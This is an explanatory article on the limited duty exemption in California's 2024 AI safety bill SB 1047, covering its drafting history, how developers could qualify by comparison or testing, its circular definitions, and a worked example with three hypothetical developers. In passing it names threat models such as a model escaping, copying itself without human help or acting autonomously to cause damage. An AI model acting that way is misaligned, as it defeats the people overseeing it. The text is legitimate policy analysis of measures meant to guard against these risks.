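# The limited duty exemption in California's SB 1047 and why it was dropped

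## SB 1047 and the place of the exemption in it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies training the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. For its first four months, the bill would have let developers avoid most of those duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no dangerous capability and would not come close to having one. Drafts from mid-April onwards called this the limited duty exemption. An Assembly committee removed it in June 2024, two months before separate amendments changed the standard of conduct developers would have had to meet.

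### Authors, sponsors and purpose

In September 2023 Wiener had introduced an earlier bill on the subject, SB 294, an intent bill (one that states aims and leaves the working rules for later), according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Wikipedia article on SB 1047. Senators Richard Roth and Henry Stern coauthored the 2024 bill with him. It had three co-sponsors (in California, outside organisations that propose a bill or campaign for it): the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing on April 2, lists the co-sponsors and the bill's opponents: the trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry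 associations under the California Chamber of Commerce.

Wiener's concern, set out in the bill's opening legislative findings, was that people might use future AI models to create weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. Chamber of Progress called this "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee's staff answered that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, wrote in support of the bill.

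The exemption concerned only the duties of developers, the central part of SB 1047. The bill also included whistleblower protections, identity checks on customers of large computing centres, and a public computing cluster named CalCompute.

### The bill's terms

Those duties applied to *covered models*. In the drafts of spring 2024, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the same threshold that President Biden's executive order on AI had set for reporting to the federal government. A model was also covered if its training used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match the 2024 performance, on common benchmarks, of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The June 5 text narrowed the definition to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million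 in computing power.

What the drafters wanted to find among these models was a *hazardous capability*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version of April 8, defines it as a covered model's capacity to be put to use in bringing about any of four harms, where the harm would be significantly harder to cause if nobody had access to a covered model:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
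- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by an AI model acting autonomously, through conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human undertook it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A *critical harm* was one of these harms itself, and much of the bill depended on distinguishing it from a hazardous capability. A model could have a hazardous capability without any critical harm resulting if its developer's safeguards kept people from exploiting it. A developer without the exemption could comply with the bill in that way. The exemption was for a model that lacked the capability in the first place.

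The definition used as its baseline a world in which nobody had access to "a covered model", meaning any covered model. On that wording, a developer could not clear its own model by showing that a rival's covered model already gave a would-be attacker the same help, but it could do so by showing that the help was available from a textbook or a smaller model.

Supporters of the bill disagreed about whether its $500 million damage threshold was too high or too low. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, told the Judiciary Committee that the figure was remarkably high and that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It wanted the figure removed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Thoughts on SB 1047* (2024), thought the threshold for massive harm was somewhat too low, though not a terrible choice. The institute's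 point about testing applies especially to the exemption, because a developer seeking it had to judge before training whether damage might reach that amount.

Developers also had to consider how a model could be changed after training. A *post-training modification* was any later change to what a model could do, such as fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), giving it tools, removing its safeguards or building it into other software. A hazardous capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. A *derivative model* was a copy of an existing model, modified or not, or a combination of one with other software, but not a model trained entirely independently. The main duties, and the exemption from them, applied to the developer of the original model.

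The central duty was to write and follow a *safety and security protocol*, a documented plan for managing a model's risks over its whole life. The plan had to identify tests sufficient to rule out a hazardous capability, describe the conditions for a full shutdown, and be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer was following it. It also had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and build a way to shut it down.

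The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division within the California Department of Technology to oversee developers. The division would have received their certifications, issued guidance, accredited outside auditors and published anonymised reports of safety incidents. The Attorney General would have enforced the law. In the version before the Judiciary Committee in April, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

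### Why a computing threshold was not enough

Computing power is a convenient trigger for duties that begin before a model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts and an outsider can check the figure. Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities in the same way. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a dangerous ability such as helping to make a biological weapon involves only one task or a handful of them. In defending the threshold, Wiener himself told the Judiciary Committee that the average performance of AI models follows predictably from the number of operations in training, whereas performance on any individual task follows less predictably.

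Wiener presented 10^26 operations as the point where testing became prudent. The largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25, a tenth as many. Tests by developers and independent auditors suggested that those models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs. He argued that nobody could rule out such capabilities in models above the threshold without testing them. Some models above it would therefore turn out to be harmless, and a law with no other filter would have treated them the same as the dangerous ones.

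Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, tests it thoroughly and finds that it would not help with any of the listed harms. A second developer then plans a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and expects it to do worse on every relevant benchmark. Both are covered models. Under the threshold alone, the second developer would have to meet the full set of duties for a model expected to be weaker than one that has already passed testing. Such cases would have become more common, because the spring definition was tied to 2024 performance. As training methods improved, more developers would have met that fixed standard with models well behind the best of their day.

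The industry coalition objected that the bill's threshold equated size with risk. Its members wrote that this made the bill too broad, because it burdened large but responsible models, and too narrow, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. They also expected the threshold to be obsolete within a year. The exemption addressed the objection that the bill was too broad, but not the objection that it was too narrow, because it applied only to models above the threshold.

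Greenblatt similarly writes that the drafters wanted to put requirements only on models that could cause massive harm. Because it is difficult to target those models precisely, the drafters used the computing threshold to leave out the great majority of models and the exemption to release covered models that posed no such danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, likewise credits the exemption with handling false positives well in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), since a developer whose model was less capable than others known to be harmless had only to point that out.

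The $100 million condition of June 5 also narrowed the class, but by training cost. Mowshowitz expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million within the year. He cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. After that, a model would need more than 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million threshold, and the minimum would keep rising as computing became cheaper, which would spare developers with smaller budgets. A company that spent $150 million on a harmless model would still have exceeded the threshold, and only the exemption addressed that case.

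### From "shall" to "may"

The exemption was in the bill when Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, under the name "positive safety determination". The introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to determine whether it could make one before training a covered model that was not a derivative model. To make one, the developer had to conclude that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a reasonable margin of safety and for post-training modifications. The developer then had to certify the basis for this conclusion to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. The Judiciary Committee's staff treated the determination as central to developers' obligations.

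The industry coalition opposing the bill argued that it would end the training of frontier models, because a developer must train a model in order to test it but could not train it until it had made a positive safety determination. The staff replied that a developer had to determine *whether* it could make one. If it could not, it was free to train the model once it had put the required protections in place. The staff also predicted that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training. The staff read the bill's wording correctly, but the coalition's mistake was easy to make because the provision was mandatory but had a title that suggested permission. The drafters soon changed both the title and the verb.

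The April 8 draft still used "shall determine". The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) says instead that a developer "may determine whether the covered model qualifies for a limited duty exemption". The bill's official digest changed to match, saying the bill would "authorize" the determination rather than "require" it. The test stayed the same. The new definition repeats the old one almost word for word, including the margin for safety and the allowance for post-training modifications, and developers still had to certify under penalty of perjury.

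The change of verb nevertheless altered a developer's legal position. Under the earlier wording, a company that skipped the initial assessment would have broken the law even if it took on every safety duty. Under the new wording, it could ignore the exemption and begin with the duties, which now applied by default to every covered model that was not derivative. But according to the April 16 digest, developers without an exemption would also have to certify their compliance annually under penalty of perjury, a phrase that does not appear in the April 8 digest.

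Wiener made the change himself; the legislative history lists it among "author's amendments", as distinct from amendments that a committee adopts by vote. The digest gives no reason for it. Wiener came closest to explaining it at what was apparently the April 23 committee hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation. He said the amendments came out of his exchange with the chair of the Judiciary Committee, and he presented several of them as clarifications. One authorised the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance that would help developers work out whether a model was covered or qualified for the exemption. Another clarified the "covered guidance" that developers had to follow, which the industry coalition had called unworkable at the April 2 hearing; the new text dropped the standards of outside experts and standards bodies from the definition.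 The new name and the "may" were probably meant as clarifications too, and Wiener probably wanted to end concern about the supposed trap without changing what a developer had to prove.

### Versions, votes and veto

The dates below come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the legislature's history of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* gives the same dates for the June to September versions, as does CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) for the hearings and floor sessions from April 23 onwards. The Legislature's enrolled bill gives the same two dates of final passage. When a committee approved the bill with amendments, the amended text usually appeared a few days after the vote.

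| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill, with the positive safety determination in it |
| March 20 | Wiener amends the bill |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it with amendments, 9–0 (text of April 8) |
| April 16 | Wiener's amendments create the limited duty exemption and make it optional |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves the bill, 11–0 |
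| April 30 | Wiener amends the bill |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments, 5–0 |
| May 21 | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| June 5 | Wiener amends the bill in the Assembly |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it, 8–0, with amendments that remove the exemption (text of June 20) |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it with amendments, 9–1 (text of July 3) |
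| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, 11–3, with amendments that replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" (text of August 19) |
| August 22 | Assembly amends the bill on the floor |
| August 28 | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments, 30–9 |
| September 9 | Legislature presents the bill to the governor (enrolled text of September 3) |
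| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill |

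## How the limited duty exemption worked

The California Legislature's text of June 5, 2024 was the last version of SB 1047 to include the limited duty exemption. Almost all of the exemption's rules are in section 22603, which the bill would have added to the state's Business and Professions Code. A developer could qualify before training, by judging that the planned model would be weaker than one already known to be harmless, or after training, by testing the finished model. In both cases, the exemption applied if the developer could "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would "not come close to possessing" one, allowing for a safety margin and post-training modifications as in earlier drafts.

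The exemption first used the reasonable assurance standard in June. The California Legislature's April wording had required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model "may come close" to a hazardous capability. Read strictly, that meant ruling out even the possibility of a possibility. The June 5 text instead required confidence in a forecast, and a new definition said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* cites that definition against critics who claimed that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. Still, the drafters did not specify what probability counted as reasonable assurance or how large the margin for safety had to be. In *Thoughts on SB 1047*, Greenblatt sketched his own definition of a hazardous capability, which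 would have counted a capability if there was more than a 10 percent chance that the model had it.

A developer would have determined for itself that its model qualified for the exemption and certified this to the Frontier Model Division. It could then have acted on that determination without official approval. The division could have charged a fee for the filing. It would have reviewed developers' certifications once a year, published a summary of its findings and advised the Attorney General about possible violations, but the bill gave it no power to refuse or withdraw an exemption.

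### Before training: comparison with a harmless model

A model can't be tested before it is trained, so the bill let a developer rely on a comparison with another model. To qualify, the planned model would need to have "lower performance on all benchmarks relevant" to the definition of a covered model and "an equal or lesser general capability" than the comparison model. The comparison model could be a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or another model that already had a limited duty exemption. The developer also had to take account of all applicable covered guidance. This included relevant guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and the best practices of developers with comparable models.

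Greenblatt did not expect developers to compare their models with non-covered ones very often, because a model above the threshold would usually be stronger than anything below it. He could imagine exceptions, such as an expensive model trained mostly on one narrow subject, or one trained by a method that used computing power very inefficiently.

Greenblatt expected comparison with exempt models to matter much more. Once one developer had shown that a model at a given level of capability qualified, every developer planning a weaker model could rely on that result. He guessed that only a few organisations, perhaps three, would be training models that might exceed every exempt model at any one time, and only they would have to show that their models qualified without such a comparison. A model exempted by comparison could also be used to exempt another, because the bill did not distinguish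 between exempt models by how they had qualified. If model B was weaker than model A, and model C was weaker than model B, then C could qualify by comparison with B, which had itself qualified by comparison with A. Each model in such a chain had to be weaker than the one before, so the reasoning was sound as long as A really was harmless and every forecast in the chain was correct.

The benchmark condition had a drafting error. It applied to benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", the bill's definition of a covered model. In April, that subdivision mentioned common benchmarks as part of the 2024 performance test. The June 5 amendments deleted the test, including the mention of benchmarks, but left the cross-reference in place. Read literally, the condition then covered no benchmarks, so any model would meet it. That would have left general capability, a term the bill never defined, as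 the only effective condition.

The bill instructed the Frontier Model Division to publish benchmarks and technical thresholds for the exemption by July 1, 2026, but courts could have imposed civil penalties for violations from January 1, 2026. For up to six months, a developer might have risked a penalty over a comparison for which no official benchmarks existed.

Even with a proper list of benchmarks, requiring lower performance on *all* of them was demanding. Greenblatt thought a literal interpretation could be very noisy and suggested relaxing it somewhat. If a weaker model has a 5 percent chance of outscoring a stronger one on any single benchmark, and the results are independent, it has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of outscoring it on at least one of 20 benchmarks. A developer could then lose the exemption over a result unrelated to danger.

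When a developer decided that a model qualified, it had to make a short certification, under penalty of perjury, specifying "the basis for that determination". The bill set no deadline in days, required no test results and did not name the officer who had to sign. A developer that had qualified by comparison did not have to test the model for hazardous capabilities once it existed, because the duty to test applied only to covered models that were not yet exempt.

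### After training: capability tests

A developer with no suitable model for comparison had to meet the full set of safety duties until its model became exempt. It had to secure the model, build a way to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, send the division a copy and follow all covered guidance. It also could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, might use hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

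Before testing, a developer had to set out in its protocol which tests it would run and what results would be good enough for reasonable assurance. A developer disappointed by its scores could still amend the protocol, but it had to send the new version to the division within 10 business days, so the division would have had a record of any lowered pass mark.

The drafters also specified what the tests had to allow for. The protocol had to describe in detail how the testing dealt with:

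- fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts trying to demonstrate a hazardous capability;
- post-training modifications more generally;
- the reasonable margin for safety;
- the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or to create another covered model with hazardous capabilities.

It also had to contain enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests.

The bill did not make clear how much modification a developer had to anticipate. Its definition of a post-training modification included additional training, with no limit on the amount. Greenblatt, writing about an earlier draft, asked whether training a model for ten times as long would count. He proposed considering only modifications that used less than 25 percent of the original computing power and cost, with methods available within the next two years. Under the June 5 text, a model fine-tuned with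 more than 25 percent of the original's computing power no longer counted as a derivative model. A court would probably have applied that limit to post-training modifications too, since it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for changes large enough to produce what the bill treated as a different model. But the bill did not explicitly apply the limit to those modifications, and it included no time limit like the one Greenblatt proposed.

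After training, the developer had to carry out tests "sufficient to determine if a limited duty exemption applies", even if it did not want an exemption. It then had to certify, again under penalty of perjury, that it had complied with the requirements of section 22603. This certification was much fuller than the one before training. It had to include the basis for the developer's conclusion about the exemption and "the specific methodology and results of the capability testing". Under the April 16 text, only a developer that concluded its model was exempt had to file it. By June 5 the bill required a certification whatever the test results, so the division would also have received results for models that failed.

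A developer had to file the certification "within 90 days", apparently counted from the determination, or within 30 days after the model went into commercial, public or widespread use, whichever came first. A developer could therefore release a model before filing anything, which suggests that the exemption began when the developer made the determination, not when the division received the certification.

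### Honest mistakes and unreasonable exemptions

Because a developer could misjudge an untrained model without being careless, the bill protected developers that made "a good faith error" about an exemption. The developer had to report the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing the model's training and stop operating the model until it met the duties for non-exempt models. Mowshowitz writes in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) that an exempt developer's remaining job was to watch events in case it was mistaken, and that a developer that reported in time, stopped and then complied would be "fully in the clear".

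The 30 days ran from the end of training, not from the discovery of the error, so a developer that found the problem on day 31 was too late, however promptly it reported it. A developer exempt by comparison had no duty to test for hazardous capabilities, so it might not discover the error in time unless it tested voluntarily. Stopping operation would have had little effect if the developer had already published the model's weights (its numerical parameters), since other people could keep running their copies.

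The rule also applied only to exemptions made before training. A developer that used it was in compliance with "this subdivision", which dealt only with comparisons. A developer qualifying by testing might still have been running its tests 30 days after training, and the bill gave it no separate grace period.

If the good-faith rule did not apply, a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption was protected only if its claim had been reasonable. Under subdivision (h), relying on an unreasonable exemption did not relieve a developer of its obligations, so the safety duties would have applied to it from the start. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer failed to take into account reasonably foreseeable risks of harm, or weaknesses in capability testing, that led to an inaccurate determination. A developer whose testing was poor but whose model was harmless would not have violated this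 rule, because its determination would have been accurate.

The bill tied foreseeability to what other people already knew. A risk or a weakness in testing was reasonably foreseeable if, by the time the developer released the model, someone in either of two groups had already identified it:

- any other developer of a comparable or comparably powerful model;
- NIST, the Frontier Model Division, or an independent standard-setting or testing organisation that either of them cited.

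The release date mattered because it could come many months after a certification made before training. A developer that certified in January and released its model in December had to account for every risk these bodies identified in between. The rule did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so on a literal reading a company might have had to foresee a risk known only inside a rival's laboratory. The rule also made a risk foreseeable "if" one of these bodies had identified it, not "only if", which left open whether a court could find a risk foreseeable on other grounds.

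Neither rule covered an error that a developer discovered after the 30 days had passed and that nobody could have foreseen at release. Subdivision (h) did not treat such an exemption as unreasonable, which implies that the developer had been entitled to rely on it. But the bill defined the exemption in the present tense, as applying if the developer "can" provide reasonable assurance, and a developer that had just learned of a dangerous capability plainly could not. The sensible reading is that the exemption ended at that point and the safety duties began, without penalties for past conduct, but the bill set out no procedure or timetable for this.

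### Duties an exempt developer escaped and kept

Greenblatt wrote that a developer whose tests came up negative was "free from any obligations". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that an exempt model was subject to none of the bill's downstream requirements. Both descriptions are nearly right about the safety duties in section 22603, but several other obligations remained.

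| Obligation | Exempt by comparison | Exempt by testing | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown capability, and safety and security protocol | No | Until exempt | Yes |
| Capability tests after training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against critical harm before release | No | No | Yes |
| Certification of the basis for the determination | Yes | Yes, with test results | Yes, with test results |
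| Annual certification signed by a senior officer | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of theft or escape of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of certain dangerous behaviour or misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public price schedule, if it sells access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exemption gave the most relief when a developer released a model. Only a developer without an exemption had to put safeguards in place to stop people from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. Such a developer also had to impose reasonable requirements on developers of derivative models and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that others could trace the model's actions and any resulting harm back to it. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Every year, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had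 to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, describing the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient.

The exemption removed only some of the duty to report safety incidents. The bill listed four kinds of incident, which a developer had to report within 72 hours of learning of them. Theft or escape of a model's weights counted only if the model had no exemption. A similar exception covered failures of technical or administrative controls, although it is unclear whether it applied to every such failure or only to failures of controls on modifying the model. The developer of an exempt model still had to report any unrequested, autonomous behaviour that materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability, and any unauthorised use of a hazardous capability. An exempt model should have had no hazardous capability, so either report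 would usually have been evidence that the exemption was wrong.

The whistleblower rules were also a check on self-certification. A developer could not prevent employees from telling the Attorney General that they had reasonable cause to believe it was violating section 22603, and it could not retaliate against those who did. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing hazardous capabilities, the people most likely to know if a company had ignored a bad test result. Every developer had to offer an anonymous internal channel for such complaints and update the person who had complained at least monthly.

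A developer that sold access to an exempt model still had to publish a uniform price schedule and could not discriminate unlawfully among customers. If it rented computing power, the operator of the computing cluster had to check the developer's identity, because those checks depended on how much computing a customer used. The bill also expressly left duties under other laws in place.

The main duties applied only to non-derivative models, so derivative models escaped them without needing an exemption. The Assembly committee's staff saw a loophole in this limit. The definition of a derivative model did not require a different owner, so a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to other hardware and claim that the copy was a derivative. The developer would still have owed the duties for the original, including safeguards against the misuse of derivatives, so the tactic might have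 failed in court. But a developer could have tried it without filing any certification about hazardous capabilities.

### The circular definitions

The June 5 amendments made two of the bill's central definitions depend on each other. The April 16 definition of a hazardous capability was based on whether a harm would be significantly harder to cause without access to any covered model. The June 5 text changed this to access to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". But a model qualified for the exemption only if it had no hazardous capability, so neither hazardous capability nor exemption could be determined without first determining the other.

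The two definitions allow opposite answers for a dangerous model, such as a covered model that would give someone making a biological weapon real help that nothing else provides.

1. Assume that M qualifies for the exemption. In the world used for comparison, only covered models that do not qualify are missing, so attackers still have M. Making the weapon is no harder in that world. M therefore has no hazardous capability, and it qualifies, as assumed.
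2. Assume that M does not qualify. In the world used for comparison, M is missing, and making the weapon is significantly harder. M therefore has a hazardous capability, and it does not qualify, as assumed.

Both answers are consistent with the text. This problem does not arise for a harmless model, which gives attackers no help under either assumption. The definitions therefore failed for exactly the models they were meant to identify.

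A court would very probably have rejected the first answer, since the bill also directed courts to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes. The natural solution is to consider models in the order in which developers seek exemptions. When the first developer applies the test, no covered model is exempt yet, so it compares its model with a world that has no covered models, as under the April wording. If that model qualifies, the next developer includes it in the world used for comparison. The drafters probably wanted this result, so that a developer would not be held responsible for help that people could already get from an exempt model.

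Even on that reading, each exemption would have raised the baseline for judging later models. If each new model gave attackers slightly more help than the last exempt one, no single model might have made a harm "significantly" easier, but the total increase could have been large. The requirement that a model not come close to having a hazardous capability worked against this, but closeness depended on the same shifting definition.

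The Assembly committee's staff criticised a different overlap, in which the bill defined a critical harm only by referring to the list of harms in its definition of hazardous capability. This was untidy but not circular, because the list did not depend on the meaning of critical harm.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, SB 1047 has become law in its June 5 form, and three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are training models in 2026. 10^26 operations cost $70 million, the lower of the two estimates by Jack Clark that Mowshowitz cites. At that price, a model reaches the $100 million cost threshold at about 1.43 × 10^26 operations.

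Alder spends $150 million on the most capable model yet, using about 2.1 × 10^26 operations. There is no more capable model, either exempt or clearly harmless, to compare it with, so Alder takes on the full safety duties, writes its protocol and trains the model, finishing on March 1. On April 15 it completes its tests, finds no hazardous capability and determines that the model is exempt. It releases the model on May 1. Alder must file its certification by May 31, 30 days after release, because that date comes before July 14, 90 days after the determination.

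Birch plans a model costing $110 million and trained with about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. It expects the model to be weaker than Alder's on every relevant benchmark. On June 10, before training it, Birch certifies that the model is exempt, based on the comparison with Alder's. Birch trains the model without a safety and security protocol and finishes on September 1, so its good-faith period ends on October 1.

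Cedar spends $56 million on a model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. This is not a covered model, so Cedar needs no exemption and files nothing. This would be true even if better training methods made the model as capable as Alder's, because the June 5 text no longer covered models based on their performance.

The June 5 text also changed how courts would calculate penalties. The maximum was now a percentage of the cost of the computing power used in training, at average market prices for cloud computing, where the April text had used the whole cost of development apart from labour. If the three developers paid average market prices, the limits would be:

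| Developer | Computing cost | First violation (10 percent) | Any later violation (30 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $150 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| Birch | $110 million | $11 million | $33 million |
| Cedar | $56 million | None: not a covered model | None: not a covered model |

A first violation and one later violation could thus cost Alder up to $60 million and Birch up to $44 million. The bill did not specify when several failures involving the same model would count as separate violations. A court could also order a developer to delete a model, but only in response to death, bodily harm, theft, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety.

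Now suppose that on September 20, Birch finds that its model unexpectedly outperforms Alder's on several benchmarks. Its comparison has failed, even if the model is harmless. Birch reports the error by October 1, stops operating the model and puts the missing protections and protocol in place. It faces no penalty and, after this delay, can test the model under the protocol. If it finds no hazardous capability, it can claim an exemption based on its own results.

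If Birch makes the same discovery on October 20, the good-faith period is over. If the model also turns out to have a hazardous capability, whether Birch's exemption was reasonable depends on what others had identified by the time it released the model. If another developer had already found that Birch's training method produced models far more dangerous than their benchmark scores suggested, and Birch had ignored this, the exemption was unreasonable. Birch would have owed the safety duties from the start and could face a penalty of up to $11 million for a first violation. Anyone at Birch who knew in June that the certification was false could also be prosecuted for perjury.

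Alder could instead lose its exemption. In this scenario, a testing organisation that NIST has cited shows on November 10 that modest fine-tuning gives Alder's model a hazardous capability. Alder can no longer provide reasonable assurance, so it must take on the safety duties to keep offering the model. Its liability for the preceding months depends on whether anyone on the bill's list had identified the weakness by May 1, when Alder released the model. If another developer had found the same weakness in a comparable model in April and Alder had failed to take it into account, Alder's exemption was unreasonable, and it could face a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation.

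Birch's certification was accurate in June, when Alder's model was still exempt, but Birch has now lost its only evidence that its own model is safe. Neither Alder nor the Frontier Model Division has to warn Birch, and the good-faith period ended on October 1. If Birch released its model on October 15, the weakness was found too late to make its exemption unreasonable on the listed grounds, although Birch would now have to test the model or adopt the safety duties. If Birch plans to release the model on December 1, the law treats the weakness as foreseeable, because the testing organisation identified it before that date. If Birch then released the model without taking the weakness into account, and the model turned out to have the same hazardous capability, its exemption would be unreasonable and Birch would face the same penalties as a developer that never had an exemption.

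## The case for exempting models without dangerous capabilities

Ryan Greenblatt and Zvi Mowshowitz made most of the case for the limited duty exemption. Both supported SB 1047 and thought the exemption kept the bill's burdens away from harmless models. Their main premise came from Senator Wiener, who in April 2024 presented 10^26 operations as the point at which a developer should start testing. On that view, a model above the threshold needed testing but could turn out to be safe. The bill's three co-sponsors did not make their support conditional on the exemption. Assembly committee staff still listed all three as sponsors in the June analysis that proposed removing it.

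### Duties for dangerous models only

The safety duties in SB 1047 were meant to keep hazardous capabilities from causing critical harms. If a model has no such capability, even after modification, its developer prevents no critical harm by meeting those duties, but still pays for the security, the shutdown system and the paperwork. Yoshua Bengio also focused on capability in his statement of support, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted. He wanted tests and safety measures for systems "beyond a certain level of capability".

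With an exemption, the computing threshold could stay low enough to catch dangerous models early, because developers of harmless models above it could claim the exemption. Raising the threshold enough to leave out every harmless model would probably leave out some dangerous ones too, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. Doctors do something similar when they follow a cheap screening test, which produces many false alarms, with a more accurate one.

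The exemption mattered more if many covered models lacked hazardous capabilities, and Greenblatt expected most of the early ones to lack them. Nobody had yet tested these models, but he thought the next generation just above 10^26 operations, such as GPT-5, would probably not have hazardous capabilities, and that models might not acquire them until well above the threshold. He therefore warned against treating the exemption as an edge case, since models with "limited" duties might be very common. If he was right, the bill without the exemption would have applied mostly to harmless models in its first years.

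Even a perfectly run exemption could only be as well targeted as the definition of hazardous capability behind it. Greenblatt, who thought the bill's bar was somewhat low, sketched a higher one. A model would have counted as hazardous if there was more than a 10 percent chance that it could do any of the following:

- survive and copy itself without human help, earning over $1 billion in total, if nobody campaigned to stop it;
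- more than double the speed of a competent team working on cyberattacks, or of AI research;
- make it about five times cheaper, per vote, to swing a US election;
- enable fewer than 20 committed and moderately competent people to kill over a million people in one incident.

He called the list premature and half-baked, and was more confident that the bar should be higher than that the list set it at the right level. A higher bar would have left more models exempt for longer. He also thought the difference might be small in practice, because models that could double a competent country's capacity for cyberattacks might arrive very soon after models that could cause $500 million in damage.

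### Testing once at the frontier

Showing that a new model is harmless is expensive when nobody has built anything like it, but it should be much cheaper when the model is weaker than one that has already passed. The comparison rule let developers rely on the earlier demonstration, so only the few organisations at the frontier would have borne the full cost.

Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* used the exemption to answer the claim that the bill would crush smaller companies. He argued that filing would cost very little compared with training a covered model, and that the main expense would be safety measures for developers that could not or would not get an exemption. Most companies would not train covered models, and those that trained them after the leaders had would find exemptions increasingly easy to get. The highest costs would fall on the companies with the most money and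 the least understood models. That would also make the bill poorly suited to protecting the leading companies from competition, which some critics took to be its purpose.

But a developer could rely on a comparison with a stronger model only if that model was harmless too. Mowshowitz left this out in February, when he joked that a developer's model would become "positively safe" as soon as someone else had a substantially better one. In June, he wrote more accurately in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a developer had to be behind the frontier of models *without* hazardous capabilities. Once the leading models had such capabilities, a company slightly behind them could not have used them for comparison. Greenblatt accepted this, and expected every organisation building models at that level to need safety protocols.

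The sharing also depended on the leading developers being willing to claim exemptions. The bill did not require them to, although most would have had good reason. But a company that already took the required precautions would have gained less from an exemption, and claiming one would have given its rivals a model to compare theirs with. If it did not claim one, the next developer would have had to do the work again.

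### Open release

The exemption mattered most to developers that wanted to release a model's weights openly, so that anyone could download and modify the model. Critics often said that the bill would ban open models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Greenblatt considered a misconception. A developer could publish an exempt model as freely as one the bill did not cover. It could also freely publish a fine-tuned version of another company's model, as long as that version still counted as derivative. A developer whose model might be the strongest yet had to protect the weights during training, but could publish them once tests found no hazardous capability.

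The developer of a model that failed could not release it while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. That risk is very hard to reduce in an open model because users can remove the developer's safeguards. The bill therefore effectively prohibited the open release of models with hazardous capabilities, although it contained no explicit ban. The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down did not prevent open release, because it covered only the copies they controlled. Mowshowitz complained that this limit was a special favour to open models and made the requirement less useful for safety.

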